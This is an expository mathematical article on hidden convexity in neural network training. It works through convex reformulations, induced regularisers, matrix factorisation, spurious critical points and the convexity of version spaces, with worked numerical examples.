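# Hidden convexity in neural network training

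## Convex losses, non-convex training and the space of functions

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. Training means choosing weights that bring the network's outputs on a set of examples close to given targets, and a loss function measures the remaining error. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and takes a small step downhill. It is not guaranteed to reach the lowest point, because the loss is generally not a convex function of the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an account of deep learning theory, lists valleys, saddles and many equivalent parametrisations among the obstacles.

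But the same loss is usually convex as a function of the network's outputs. For some networks, a change of variables can exploit this to turn the whole training problem into a convex one with the same optimal value. This is called hidden convexity.

### Convex sets, convex functions, log-concave densities

A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. A disc is convex; the circle around its edge is not. A function $f$ is convex if the chord between two points of its graph never runs below the graph:

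$$f(tu + (1-t)v) \le t f(u) + (1-t) f(v) \quad \text{for all } u, v \text{ and } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

A smooth function of one variable is convex exactly when $f'' \ge 0$ everywhere. With several variables, $f$ is convex exactly when its Hessian, the matrix of second partial derivatives, has no negative eigenvalues at any point. These eigenvalues are the curvatures of $f$ along certain perpendicular directions. Udell (2025) warns students in *Optimality conditions and convexity* that non-negative eigenvalues at a single point do not prove convexity. Functions with kinks can also be convex, such as $|x|$ and $\max(0,x)$.

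Convexity matters for optimisation because every local minimum of a convex function is global. Suppose $u$ is a local minimum of a convex function $f$ and some other point $v$ has a lower value, $f(v) < f(u)$. By the chord inequality, the value of $f$ a fraction $t$ of the way from $u$ to $v$ is at most $(1-t)f(u) + tf(v)$, which is less than $f(u)$ whenever $0 < t \le 1$. So $f$ takes lower values at points arbitrarily close to $u$, which contradicts $u$ being a local minimum. If $f$ is also differentiable, any point where its gradient is zero is a global minimum.

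In *Convex Optimization*, Boyd and Vandenberghe separate easy problems from hard ones by convexity, rejecting the older view that the dividing line is linearity. Their example of how people handle non-convex problems is neural network training, which uses a local method. This works on large problems but gives no information about how far the answer is from the best one.

What follows relies mainly on two rules. A sum of convex functions is convex, and a convex function stays convex when one substitutes an affine expression (linear plus a constant) for its argument. Substituting a non-linear expression can destroy convexity.

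A log-concave density is the probabilistic counterpart of a convex training problem. *Log-concavity and strong log-concavity* (2014) defines a density as log-concave if it has the form $p = e^{-\varphi}$ with $\varphi$ convex, or equivalently if its logarithm is concave. The function $\varphi$ corresponds to the loss. Examples include Gaussian densities, the Laplace density and the uniform density on a bounded convex set. In *Recent progress in log-concave density estimation*, Samworth (2017) suggests thinking of log-concave densities as having a single peak and exponentially decaying tails. Integrating out some of the variables preserves log-concavity, but mixing densities may not. For example, the average of two Gaussian densities with distant centres has two peaks.

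### From weights to functions

The standard object of the theory is the two-layer ReLU network,

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \alpha_j \max(0,\; w_j \cdot x).$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ neurons forms a weighted sum $w_j \cdot x$ and passes it on if it is positive, and otherwise passes on zero; this operation is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit. The output adds up the results with outer weights $\alpha_j$. (Appending a constant 1 to $x$ gives every neuron an adjustable threshold.) Given examples $(x_i, y_i)$, training minimises

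$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \beta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \left( \|w_j\|^2 + \alpha_j^2 \right).$$

The second sum, a penalty on squared weights with strength $\beta$, is called weight decay. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the name comes from how the penalty alone would shrink the weights at each training step. It also notes that, for some optimisers, adding the penalty may not be equivalent to shrinking the weights directly. The convex reformulations concern the penalty.

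Both common choices of $\ell$ are convex in the outputs. The squared loss $\tfrac12 (f-y)^2$ has second derivative 1 in $f$. For classification, the network has one output per class, and the cross-entropy loss is $\log \sum_k e^{f_k} - f_c$, where $c$ is the correct class. The first term is the log-sum-exp function, which can be proved convex with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second term is linear.

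The non-convexity must therefore come from how outputs depend on weights. Berner, Elbrächter and Grohs (2019), in *How degenerate is the parametrization of neural networks*, call this dependence the realisation map. It takes a point in parameter space (a full setting of the weights) to a point in function space (the input-output function those weights compute). The training loss is a convex function applied after this map. If the map were affine, the second rule above would make training convex. It is affine in linear regression, and in a two-layer network whose inner weights $w_j$ are frozen so that only the $\alpha_j$ are trained.

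When both layers are trained, the variable $\alpha_j$ multiplies a function of the variable $w_j$. Zeger and Pilanci trace the non-convexity to this product in *Unveiling Hidden Convexity in Deep Learning*. The ReLU can also make the loss non-convex, even when $\alpha$ is fixed. With $\alpha = 1$, fitting one neuron to the target 2 at the input 1 gives the loss $\tfrac12(2 - \max(0,w))^2$, which equals 2 for every negative $w$ and falls to 0 at $w = 2$. This loss is not convex, because it is still 2 at $w = 0$, where the chord from $w = -1$ to $w = 2$ has height $4/3$.

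The realisation map is also many-to-one. Reordering the neurons doesn't change the function, and neither does multiplying $w_j$ by some $c > 0$ while dividing $\alpha_j$ by $c$. *Flat oceans* (2026) points out that neither symmetry yields convex sets of weights, since the reorderings are isolated points and the rescalings generally trace out curves. It is therefore implausible that the loss is convex in the weights. A trained network and a reordered copy of it have the same loss. If the loss were convex, it could be no higher at the average of their weights, where the neurons that swapped places are identical.

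A small change in the function a network computes can also require a large change in its weights. Berner and colleagues give the example of a single neuron with inner weights $(r, 0)$ and outer weight 0, which computes the zero function. The function $\tfrac1k \max(0, x_2)$ gets arbitrarily close to zero as $k$ grows, but any weights that produce it have an inner vector along the second axis, so they lie at least a distance $r$ from the original weights. A local minimum among weights therefore need not be a local minimum among functions.

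Optimising over functions instead of weights makes the loss convex, but for a network of fixed small width the domain is then non-convex. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (Petersen, Raslan and Voigtlaender, 2018) shows that the set of functions a fixed architecture can compute is not convex, except possibly when the activation function is a polynomial. For example, a single ReLU neuron with one input and no threshold can compute $\max(0,x)$ or $\max(0,-x)$, but computing their average, $|x|/2$, takes two neurons.

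### A worked example with two weights

The smallest case where the exchange pays off has one neuron, no ReLU and one data point. Let $f(x) = a \cdot w \cdot x$, and fit $y = 2$ at $x = 1$ with weight decay:

$$L(a,w) = \tfrac12 (2 - aw)^2 + \tfrac12 (a^2 + w^2).$$

Write $r = 2 - aw$ for the error. Setting both partial derivatives to zero gives $a = wr$ and $w = ar$, hence $a = ar^2$. Either both weights are zero, or $r = \pm 1$. The case $r = 1$ gives $a = w$ and $aw = 1$, so $a = w = 1$ or $a = w = -1$. The case $r = -1$ would need $a = -w$ and $aw = 3$, which is impossible. There are three stationary points, then, and the Hessian tells them apart:

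$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 + w^2 & 2aw - 2 \\ 2aw - 2 & 1 + a^2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At the origin, the Hessian has diagonal entries 1 and off-diagonal entries $-2$, so its eigenvalues are 3 and $-1$. The loss is 2 there, and it rises along the line $a = -w$ and falls along the line $a = w$, so the origin is a saddle. The two minima are at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, where both eigenvalues are 2 and the loss is $\tfrac12 + 1 = 1.5$. The origin is halfway between the minima but has a higher loss than either, which violates the chord inequality.

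Now notice that the network uses $a$ and $w$ only through their product $\theta = aw$. One can minimise in two stages: pick $\theta$, then pick the cheapest pair of weights with that product. Since $(|a| - |w|)^2 \ge 0$, the penalty $\tfrac12(a^2 + w^2)$ is at least $|aw| = |\theta|$, and it reaches that value when $|a| = |w|$. Therefore

$$\min_{a,w} L(a,w) = \min_{\theta} \; \tfrac12 (2 - \theta)^2 + |\theta|.$$

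The right-hand side is a sum of two convex functions. Its slope is $\theta - 3$ for negative $\theta$ and $\theta - 1$ for positive $\theta$, so it decreases until $\theta = 1$ and increases afterwards. Its single minimum is 1.5, the same as the minimum over the weights. Both of the old minima correspond to $\theta = 1$. The saddle corresponds to $\theta = 0$, where the new function has a kink but is still decreasing, with slope $-3$ on the left and $-1$ on the right. The origin was stationary in the weights only because changing $a$ or $w$ alone leaves their product at zero.

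A larger penalty would not have made the original problem convex. If we replace the factor $\tfrac12$ in front of $a^2 + w^2$ by $\lambda/2$, the eigenvalues of the Hessian at the origin become $\lambda \pm 2$. For $\lambda \ge 2$, the origin is the only minimum instead of a saddle. But at $a = t$, $w = -t$, the smaller eigenvalue is $\lambda - 2 - t^2$, which is negative when $t$ is large enough.

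Without the penalty, the loss is $\tfrac12(ab - \sigma)^2$. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (Moon, 2026) studies the path of gradient descent on this loss. Its global minima are all the points on the hyperbola $ab = \sigma$. For $\sigma = 2$, the points $(1,2)$ and $(2,1)$ both fit perfectly, but their midpoint does not, since its product is 2.25. All points on the hyperbola correspond to the same value of $\theta$.

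The penalty $|\theta|$ is known in statistics as the lasso, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same two-stage argument to each coordinate of a coefficient vector. Kolb, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Weight Factorization*, use the equivalence in reverse. They start with the lasso, which has kinks, and split each weight into two factors to get a smooth objective that suits gradient descent. They note that for linear regression, every minimum of the split problem is global even though the problem is non-convex.

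Here $|\theta|$ is the induced regulariser, the smallest weight penalty with which a given function can be produced. *Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) calls it the representation cost and develops the idea for deep networks. One can always write down the induced regulariser, but it is not always convex. With three factors, $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot c \cdot x$, the same reasoning gives a multiple of $|\theta|^{2/3}$, and Kolb and colleagues observe that the induced penalty is non-convex whenever there are more than two factors. The two-factor example worked because the output is linear in $\theta$ and the induced regulariser is convex.

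### Input-convex networks

Hidden convexity is easy to confuse with input convexity, which means that a network's output is a convex function of its input $x$ when the weights are fixed. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016) designed networks with this property in *Input Convex Neural Networks*. These networks require convex, non-decreasing activation functions and non-negative weights between successive hidden layers, but weights that act directly on the input may have either sign. Input convexity helps after training, when one searches for the input with the lowest output, for instance to fill in the missing pixels of an image. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) is a recent application.

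Training such a network remains a non-convex problem, as Amos and colleagues say. Convexity in the input has little to do with convexity of the training problem. The function $a \cdot w \cdot x$ is linear in $x$, and therefore convex in its input, for every choice of weights, but its training loss still has a saddle. Conversely, $-\max(0,x)$ is not convex in $x$, but it is an ordinary two-layer ReLU network of the sort to which the convex reformulations apply.

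### Three changes of variables

In real networks, no single product $\theta$ can replace the weights, and the variables that do replace them often far outnumber them. Choosing these variables so that the network's outputs depend on them linearly is called lifting. Zeger and Pilanci's comparison of convex views of network training includes three relevant choices.

One can optimise over the function itself, or just its values on the training inputs, and penalise it with the induced regulariser. One can also describe the network by a distribution that gives the weight on each possible neuron. The output is then an average over that distribution, so it is linear in the distribution. A third option is to group neurons by activation pattern, the set of training points that activate a given ReLU neuron. Within one pattern, a neuron acts on the training data as a linear function. A finite data set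 allows only finitely many patterns, so the network becomes a sum of linear models, one or two for each pattern.

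## When a change of variables makes a problem convex

"Convexification" can refer to three operations, each of which preserves something different. An invertible change of variables pairs every old point with exactly one new point. A lifting maps many settings of the weights to the same value of the new variables. For example, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have the product 1. A relaxation changes the problem itself, by allowing candidates that no weights can produce or by lowering the objective, so its optimal value is only a lower bound on the original one.

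### Invertible changes of variables

Power-control problems in communications involve sums of terms like $b\,x_1^{a_1} \cdots x_d^{a_d}$, with $b > 0$ and every $x_i$ positive. Such sums are generally not convex. Substituting $x_i = e^{u_i}$ turns each term into $b\,e^{a \cdot u}$, the exponential of a linear expression, which is convex.

Fatkhullin, He and Hu (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity*, study the general case. They take an objective $F(x) = H(c(x))$, where $c$ is invertible, the values of $c$ form a convex set and $H$ is convex on that set. Minimising $F$ over $x$ and minimising $H$ over $u = c(x)$ give the same optimal value, and $c$ matches their minimisers one to one. But invertibility alone does not guarantee that every stationary point of $F$ is a minimum. For example, on the interval $[0,1]$, substituting $u = x^2$ turns $F(x) = -x^2$ into the linear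 function $H(u) = -u$. The slope of $F$ is zero at $x = 0$, so gradient descent started there never moves, even though $F$ is at its maximum.

To exclude this, Fatkhullin and colleagues require a constant $\mu > 0$ such that

$$\|c(x) - c(y)\| \ge \mu \|x - y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y.$$

Now draw a straight line in the new variables from $c(x)$ to $c(x^*)$, where $x^*$ is a minimiser, and map it back to a curve in the old ones. Let $x_t$ be the point on the curve that corresponds to a fraction $t$ of the line, and let $D$ be the largest distance between two values of $c$. Then

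$$F(x_t) \le F(x) - t\,(F(x) - F(x^*)), \qquad \|x_t - x\| \le \frac{tD}{\mu}.$$

The first inequality is the chord inequality for $H$, and the second comes from the condition on $c$. The objective falls by at least a known amount over at most a known distance. Every local minimum is therefore global, and wherever $F$ is differentiable,

$$\|\nabla F(x)\| \ge \frac{\mu}{D}\,(F(x) - F(x^*)).$$

So a small gradient guarantees a nearly optimal value. This matters because in most applications nobody can compute the change of variables $c$, so gradient descent has to run on the original variables. For smooth objectives, Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that gradient descent with momentum comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal value, on average, in a number of steps that grows like $1/(\mu^2 \varepsilon)$ if the gradients are exact. Noisy gradients add a term of order $1/(\mu^4 \varepsilon^3)$.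 Later work, such as *Global Solutions to Non-Convex Functional Constrained Problems with Hidden Convexity* (2025), extends the approach to problems whose constraints have the same hidden structure.

The powers of $\mu$ in these rates can be very costly. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite an example by Jarre. Define new variables by $u_1 = x_1 - 1$ and $u_k = x_k + 1 - 2x_{k-1}^2$ for $k = 2, \ldots, d$. In these variables the objective is a weighted sum of squares,

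$$F = \frac{u_1^2}{4} + C\,(u_2^2 + \cdots + u_d^2), \qquad C > 0.$$

Yet in the original variables, every descent method started from $x = (-1, 1, \ldots, 1)$ needs a number of steps exponential in $d$ to reduce the value by 75%. We can see why at the minimum, where all $x_i = 1$. If we change the first new variable slightly and hold the others fixed, $x_2$ moves four times as far as $x_1$, $x_3$ four times as far as $x_2$, and so on. Hence $\mu$ is at most $4^{-(d-1)}$.

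Fatkhullin and colleagues mention neural network training as a source of hidden convexity, but the map from weights to functions does not satisfy their condition, so their convergence rates do not carry over. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons compute the same function, so the distance between the functions is zero while the distance between the weights is positive, which the condition rules out.

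### Liftings and the induced regulariser

Let $X$ stand for the training inputs, $f_\theta(X)$ for the list of outputs that a network with weights $\theta$ gives on them, and $R(\theta)$ for the penalty. If we sort weights by the outputs they produce, training becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \ell(f_\theta(X), y) + R(\theta) \;=\; \min_F \; \ell(F, y) + \tilde R(F), \qquad \tilde R(F) = \min_{\theta:\, f_\theta(X) = F} R(\theta).$$

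Here $\tilde R$ is the induced regulariser, with $\tilde R(F) = \infty$ if no weights produce $F$. The equality preserves the optimal value without requiring convexity. The weights $\theta$ are a global minimiser exactly when their outputs minimise the right-hand side and no other weights produce those outputs with a smaller penalty. In the example with two weights, $(2, \tfrac12)$ has the optimal product 1, but its penalty is 2.125 instead of the minimum of 1.

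The right-hand side is convex if $\tilde R$ is. Haeffele and Vidal (2015), in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond*, prove this for networks with the following structure:

- The output is a sum over units, the penalty is a sum over the same units, and the number of units is free.
- Multiplying all weights of a unit by $s \ge 0$ multiplies both its output and its penalty by $s^p$, with the same $p$ for both.

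For a ReLU neuron with weight decay, the output $\alpha \max(0, w \cdot x)$ and the penalty $\|w\|^2 + \alpha^2$ are both positively homogeneous of degree $p = 2$, since scaling $w$ and $\alpha$ by $s > 0$ multiplies both the output and the penalty by $s^2$.

The proof is short. Take a cheapest network for $F$ and a cheapest network for $G$. Multiply the weights of one by $t^{1/p}$ and those of the other by $(1-t)^{1/p}$, then place the two side by side as a single wider network. Its output is $tF + (1-t)G$ and its penalty is $t\tilde R(F) + (1-t)\tilde R(G)$. The cheapest network with this output can only cost less, so

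$$\tilde R(tF + (1-t)G) \le t \tilde R(F) + (1-t) \tilde R(G).$$

Haeffele and Vidal show that an optimal network never needs more units than $F$ has entries, which is $n$ for a network with one output and $n$ training examples. The convex formulation is therefore exact for every network at least that wide.

The requirement of equal powers matters more than it may seem. Suppose that scaling a unit's weights by $s$ multiplies its output by $s^2$ but its penalty by $s^4$. Splitting the unit into $k$ copies, each with its weights divided by $\sqrt{k}$, leaves the total output unchanged and divides the total penalty by $k$. With unlimited width, the penalty can therefore be made arbitrarily small. If instead the output has the higher power, convexity can fail, as in the earlier example with three factors.

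Convexity of $\tilde R$ also does not make it computable. Evaluating $\tilde R(F)$ means finding, among the networks that fit $F$ exactly, the one with the smallest penalty, which is again a non-convex problem over weights. Even its basic subproblem is hard: given a vector $v$, find the single unit of penalty at most 1 whose outputs have the largest inner product with $v$. For a ReLU neuron with a positive outer weight, this means maximising $\sum_i v_i \max(0, w \cdot x_i)$ over directions $w$. The terms with positive $v_i$ are convex in $w$, and maximising a convex function is a non-convex problem. Haeffele and Vidal therefore use $\tilde R$ only for analysis, for instance to derive a test for global optimality. Zeger and Pilanci likewise describe the problem over outputs as intractable for general networks.

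### Matrix factorisation and the nuclear norm

One case does have a formula. Consider a two-layer network without ReLUs, $f(x) = UV^\top x$, and let the training inputs be the unit vectors, so that the outputs form the matrix $Z = UV^\top$. Training with weight decay is then matrix factorisation:

$$\min_{U,V} \; \tfrac12 \|Y - UV^\top\|_F^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\left(\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2\right).$$

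The squared Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The induced regulariser is $\lambda \|Z\|_*$, where the nuclear norm $\|Z\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values of $Z$.

To see this, write the singular value decomposition as $Z = P\Sigma Q^\top$, where $P$ and $Q$ have orthonormal columns and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with the singular values on its diagonal. The factors $U = P\Sigma^{1/2}$ and $V = Q\Sigma^{1/2}$ multiply to $Z$, and each has squared norm $\|Z\|_*$, so half the sum of their squared norms is also $\|Z\|_*$. No other factorisation is cheaper, because whenever $UV^\top = Z$,

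$$\|Z\|_* = \operatorname{tr}(P^\top U V^\top Q) \le \|P^\top U\|_F \, \|V^\top Q\|_F \le \|U\|_F \|V\|_F \le \tfrac12\left(\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2\right).$$

The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because $P$ and $Q$ have orthonormal columns. With enough columns in $U$ and $V$, the training problem is therefore equivalent to the convex problem

$$\min_Z \; \tfrac12 \|Y - Z\|_F^2 + \lambda \|Z\|_*.$$

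The factor $\tfrac12$ matters. If the penalty is $\beta(\|U\|_F^2 + \|V\|_F^2)$, the induced regulariser is $2\beta\|Z\|_*$. Zeger and Pilanci leave out the $2\beta$.

In the solution given by Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele in *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks*, the minimiser has the same singular vectors as $Y$, and its singular values are those of $Y$ minus $\lambda$, with any negative results replaced by zero. For $Y = \operatorname{diag}(3, 2)$ and $\lambda = 1$ the minimiser is $\operatorname{diag}(2, 1)$. For $Y = \operatorname{diag}(3, \tfrac12)$ it is $\operatorname{diag}(2, 0)$, which a single hidden unit can produce. Weight decay thus limits the number of units in use, although the penalty has no explicit term for that number. For general training inputs the penalty on the matrix $UV^\top$ is still its nuclear norm, but there is usually no closed-form solution.

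### Relaxations

The same convex problem becomes a relaxation when the network is too narrow. Take $Y = \operatorname{diag}(3,2)$ and $\lambda = 1$ again, but allow only one hidden unit. The convex problem has value $\tfrac12(1 + 1) + 3 = 4$. Its minimiser has rank 2, but one unit can only produce matrices of rank at most 1. The best of those is $\operatorname{diag}(2, 0)$, with value $\tfrac12(1 + 4) + 2 = 4.5$.

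The bound still means that no weights can give a value below 4, so a trained network with the value 4.5 is within 0.5 of the best. If some weights attain the bound, they are globally optimal. Unless the bound is attained, a relaxation gives no guarantee about minimisers, local minima or stationary points in the original problem.

An assumption about the data can sometimes guarantee that a convex relaxation has the same solution as the original problem. In *Convex Optimization for Shallow Neural Networks*, Ergen and Pilanci relax the training of a single neuron and prove that the global minimizer is unchanged if a neuron of the same kind generated the targets (a planted model). Real data rarely satisfy this, and a convex program that needs such an assumption is weaker evidence of hidden convexity than an exact reformulation.

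### Critical points that the parametrisation creates

The main objection to explaining training by hidden convexity is that gradient descent updates the weights, so convexity in other variables may not help it. The earlier example of one ReLU neuron with weight $w$ and target 2 shows this. Its output $v = \max(0, w)$ ranges over the non-negative numbers, which form a convex set, and the loss is convex in $v$. But small changes to a negative $w$ leave the output at zero, so every negative $w$ is a local minimum, and gradient descent started at $w = -1$ stays there.

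Trager, Kohn and Bruna (2019), in *Pure and Spurious Critical Points*, give a language for this. They write the loss as $L(\theta) = \ell(\mu(\theta))$, where $\mu$ now denotes the map from weights to functions. By the chain rule,

$$dL(\theta) = d\ell(\mu(\theta)) \circ d\mu(\theta).$$

A critical point $\theta$ is pure if $\mu(\theta)$ is also a critical point of the loss among the functions the network can compute. Otherwise it is spurious, meaning that the loss has a nonzero slope at $\mu(\theta)$ in some available direction, but the image of $d\mu(\theta)$ does not contain that direction. "Spurious" here describes where a critical point comes from, so a spurious critical point may be a saddle. If the set of functions is convex and $\ell$ is smooth and convex, every pure critical point is a global minimum. Any critical point that is not a global minimum is then spurious, and convexity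 over functions does not remove it.

How much harm they do depends on the architecture. For linear networks, whose layers are matrices without ReLUs, Trager and colleagues prove that under any smooth convex loss, every non-global local minimum is pure. The loss $\tfrac12(ab - 2)^2$ shows why the origin, though critical, is not a local minimum. The nearby point $(0, \epsilon)$ has the same product, zero, and therefore the same loss. If the origin were a local minimum, $(0, \epsilon)$ would be one too for small $\epsilon$, and its gradient would vanish. That gradient is nonzero, so the origin is a saddle.

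A linear network therefore has no bad local minima if its hidden layers are wide enough to produce every matrix, because its functions then form a convex set. Narrower networks can only produce matrices of limited rank, which form a non-convex set. The squared loss still has no bad local minima in these networks, which Trager and colleagues attribute to a special property of the ordinary distance between matrices. For $3 \times 3$ matrices of rank at most 1, the squared distance to a typical target has three critical points and a single local minimum. After almost any linear change of coordinates, the squared distance is still a convex loss, but it has 39 critical points on this set, counting complex ones. In their experiments, some of these losses had several local minima.

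Levin, Kileel and Boumal (2022), in *The effect of smooth parametrizations on nonconvex optimization landscapes*, ask which parametrisations are safe whatever the loss. (They use the word "lift" for the weights, not for the functions.) Some things always transfer. Weights are globally optimal exactly when their function is, and any weights that produce a locally optimal or stationary function are themselves locally optimal or stationary. The opposite direction needs conditions:

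- **Local minima.** A local minimum at $\theta$ gives a local minimum among functions, for every continuous loss, if and only if the map is open at $\theta$. This means that small changes to the weights are enough to reach every nearby function in the realisable set.
- **Stationary points.** A stationary point at $\theta$ gives a stationary function, for every differentiable loss, if and only if the derivative of the map at $\theta$ covers all directions in which one can move within the realisable set.

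The ReLU neuron fails the openness test at $w = -1$, where small changes to $w$ produce only the output 0 and no small positive outputs. The map $x \mapsto x^3$ is open everywhere but fails the stationary-point test at 0, where its derivative vanishes. The stationary-point test is very strict because the derivative's image is always a linear subspace. The test must therefore fail wherever the realisable set has a corner or an edge.

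For matrices of rank at most $r$, written as $LR^\top$ with $r$ smaller than both dimensions, Levin and colleagues show that the map is open exactly where $L$, $R$ and $LR^\top$ have the same rank, and that stationary points give stationary matrices exactly where $L$ and $R$ both have rank $r$. Second-order stationary points, where the gradient is zero and no direction has negative curvature, give stationary matrices whatever the ranks of $L$ and $R$. Many descent methods reach such points from almost every starting point. The guarantee for second-order stationary points fails for products of three or more layers.

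Hidden convexity can also use second-order conditions to explain why a non-convex problem is easy. Levin and colleagues consider minimising $y^\top A y$ over unit vectors $y$, where $A$ is a symmetric matrix. Let $x_i$ be the squared coordinate of $y$ along the $i$-th eigenvector of $A$. The objective becomes $\sum_i \lambda_i x_i$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. This is linear in $x$, and the possible $x$ form a convex set, since they are the vectors of non-negative numbers that sum to 1. Every eigenvector is a stationary point of the original problem, but the change of variables maps second-order stationary points to stationary points of the convex problem, so every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. The argument works even though the change of variables requires the eigenvectors, which nobody knows in advance.

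Ordinary neural networks have no such general guarantee. Similar functions can require very different weights, and Petersen and colleagues proved that this happens with every activation function used in practice. Levin and colleagues conclude that the transfer of local minima fails for all network parametrisations used in practice. For shallow networks, Berner and colleagues restore a link between local minima over weights and over functions by restricting the weights to a set on which similar functions have similar weights.

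These negative results show only that some loss, not necessarily convex, has a bad local minimum at some setting of the weights. For example, for $2 \times 2$ matrices of rank at most 1, the map $LR^\top$ is not open at $L = (0,0)$, $R = (1,0)$. The squared length of the matrix's first column minus that of its second is a loss with a local minimum at these weights, even though matrices with a zero first column and an arbitrarily small nonzero second column have a lower loss. But this loss is not convex, and by the theorem of Trager and colleagues, no smooth convex loss can have a non-global local minimum there. The results also cover only losses that depend on the weights solely through the function, which excludes weight decay. Convexity over functions is therefore not enough to determine whether training has bad local minima, which depends on the loss, the penalty and the width together.

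## Convexity of the set of functions that fit the data

A data set rarely determines a single function. In the standard definition, given in Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997), a hypothesis $h$ is consistent if $h(x) = c(x)$ for every training example $x$ with label $c(x)$, and the version space is the set of all consistent hypotheses.

Mitchell's example hypotheses are yes-or-no rules about the weather, such as "sunny, warm and windy". Two such rules have no average, so it makes no sense to ask whether their version space is convex. For neural networks the question does make sense, because their outputs are numbers. "Fitting the data" then usually means one of the following:

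- **Exact interpolation:** $f(x_i) = y_i$ for every example $i$.
- **Classification with a margin:** $y_i f(x_i) \ge \kappa$, where the labels $y_i$ are $\pm 1$ and $\kappa > 0$.
- **Several classes:** $f_{c_i}(x_i) \ge f_k(x_i) + \kappa$ for every wrong class $k$, where $c_i$ is the correct class.

Each condition defines a convex set in function space. Suppose $f$ and $g$ both satisfy it, and let $h = tf + (1-t)g$ with $0 \le t \le 1$. For interpolation, $h(x_i) = ty_i + (1-t)y_i = y_i$. For the margin,

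$$y_i h(x_i) = t\,y_i f(x_i) + (1-t)\,y_i g(x_i) \ge t\kappa + (1-t)\kappa = \kappa.$$

With several classes, the same calculation works for the difference between the correct class's output and any wrong class's output. The functions that fit the data approximately, with total loss at most $\varepsilon$, also form a convex set if the loss is convex in the outputs.

Under some reasonable definitions of fitting the data, the set of functions that fit is not convex. Suppose there are three classes and we only require the correct class to be among the top two. With the correct class listed first, the outputs $(0, 3, -1)$ and $(0, -1, 3)$ both meet this requirement, but their average $(0, 1, 1)$ ranks the correct class last.

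### Linear classifiers and Bayes point machines

For the perceptron, which classifies $x$ by the sign of $w \cdot x$, the version space is convex in weight space too. Each example restricts $w$ to the half-space $y_i\, w \cdot x_i > 0$, and an intersection of half-spaces is convex. The same argument covers any model whose output is linear in the trained weights, such as a two-layer network with frozen inner weights. The set of weights that fit the data need not be convex for networks in general, as the hyperbola of perfect fits $ab = 2$ showed.

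*Bayes Point Machines* (Herbrich, Graepel and Campbell, 2001) builds a learning method on this convexity. If every consistent $w$ is equally plausible, the best prediction for a new input is the majority vote of all consistent classifiers. This vote takes a lot of computation, and in general no single linear classifier reproduces it. A Bayes point machine replaces the vote with one classifier, the centre of mass of the version space. (Rescaling $w$ doesn't change its predictions, so the method only considers weight vectors of length 1 and rescales the centre to that length.) Convexity guarantees that the centre of mass classifies every training example correctly, since it is an average of classifiers that do.

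Herbrich and colleagues prove that, for Gaussian inputs and a correct prior, the centre's average error rate is at most 0.11 higher than that of the best single classifier. The difference shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows.

The better-known support vector machine picks the classifier with the largest margin. If all training inputs have the same length, this is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the version space. This centre can be far from the centre of mass. In a long thin triangle, for example, the largest circle is next to the short side, while the centre of mass is a third of the way from that side to the opposite corner. Herbrich and colleagues cite calculations from statistical physics for random inputs with $\zeta$ examples per weight. For large $\zeta$, the error is about $0.44/\zeta$ for the centre of mass and $0.50/\zeta$ for the support vector machine. In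 their own experiments, Bayes point machines consistently did better when both methods had to fit the training data perfectly, but the advantage shrank when training errors were allowed.

Nobody can compute the centre of mass exactly for large problems, so Herbrich and colleagues estimate it by sampling. One method simulates a billiard ball bouncing around the version space, with one wall per training example, and averages over its path. Another method, which takes less computation, trains a perceptron many times on the same examples in different orders and averages the results. Again, the average fits the data because the version space is convex.

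Gilad-Bachrach, Navot and Tishby (2004), in *Bayes and Tukey Meet at the Center Point*, took a measure of how central a classifier is, extended it beyond linear classifiers, and proved a generalisation bound in terms of it. *Kernel Interpolation as a Bayes Point Machine* (2021) applies the idea to multi-layer networks. Its notion of "hidden convexity" includes "the convexity of version space when lifted to function space".

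An average of networks that fit the data also fits the data, but a network of the same size may be unable to compute it. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) therefore places the posterior mean, an average of network functions weighted by their plausibility, in the closed convex hull of the function class. This hull contains all weighted averages of functions in the class, along with the limits of those averages.

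### The objection that this is trivial

The proof of convexity doesn't rely on any property of neural networks. Any linear constraints on outputs define a convex set of functions, whether the model is a network, a decision tree or a lookup table. So one could object that the fact is trivial.

It is trivial to prove that the set of all functions that fit the data is convex, but convexity in function space can still have useful consequences. In *A Convex Approximation Framework for Neural Likelihood-Based Bayesian Inverse Problems* (2026), a network represents a likelihood function, and the objective is strictly convex in that function but non-convex in the weights. Strict convexity guarantees a single optimal function, even if many settings of the weights produce it.

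But training searches only the realisable set, the functions that the network can compute. The network's version space is the intersection of this set with the set of functions that fit the data. If the realisable set is convex, so is the intersection. The non-trivial question is whether the realisable set is convex, which depends on the architecture, as it did for the linear networks of Trager and colleagues.

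Two data points are enough to show how one neuron differs from two. If the inputs are $-1$ and $1$, we can represent each function $f$ by the point $(f(-1), f(1))$ in the plane. A single ReLU neuron without a threshold computes $\alpha \max(0, wx)$. Its outputs are $(0, \alpha w)$ if $w > 0$ and $(\alpha |w|, 0)$ if $w < 0$, so it can produce only points on the two axes. Two neurons can produce any point $(p, q)$ in the plane, because $p\max(0,-x) + q\max(0,x)$ equals $p$ at $-1$ and $q$ at $1$.

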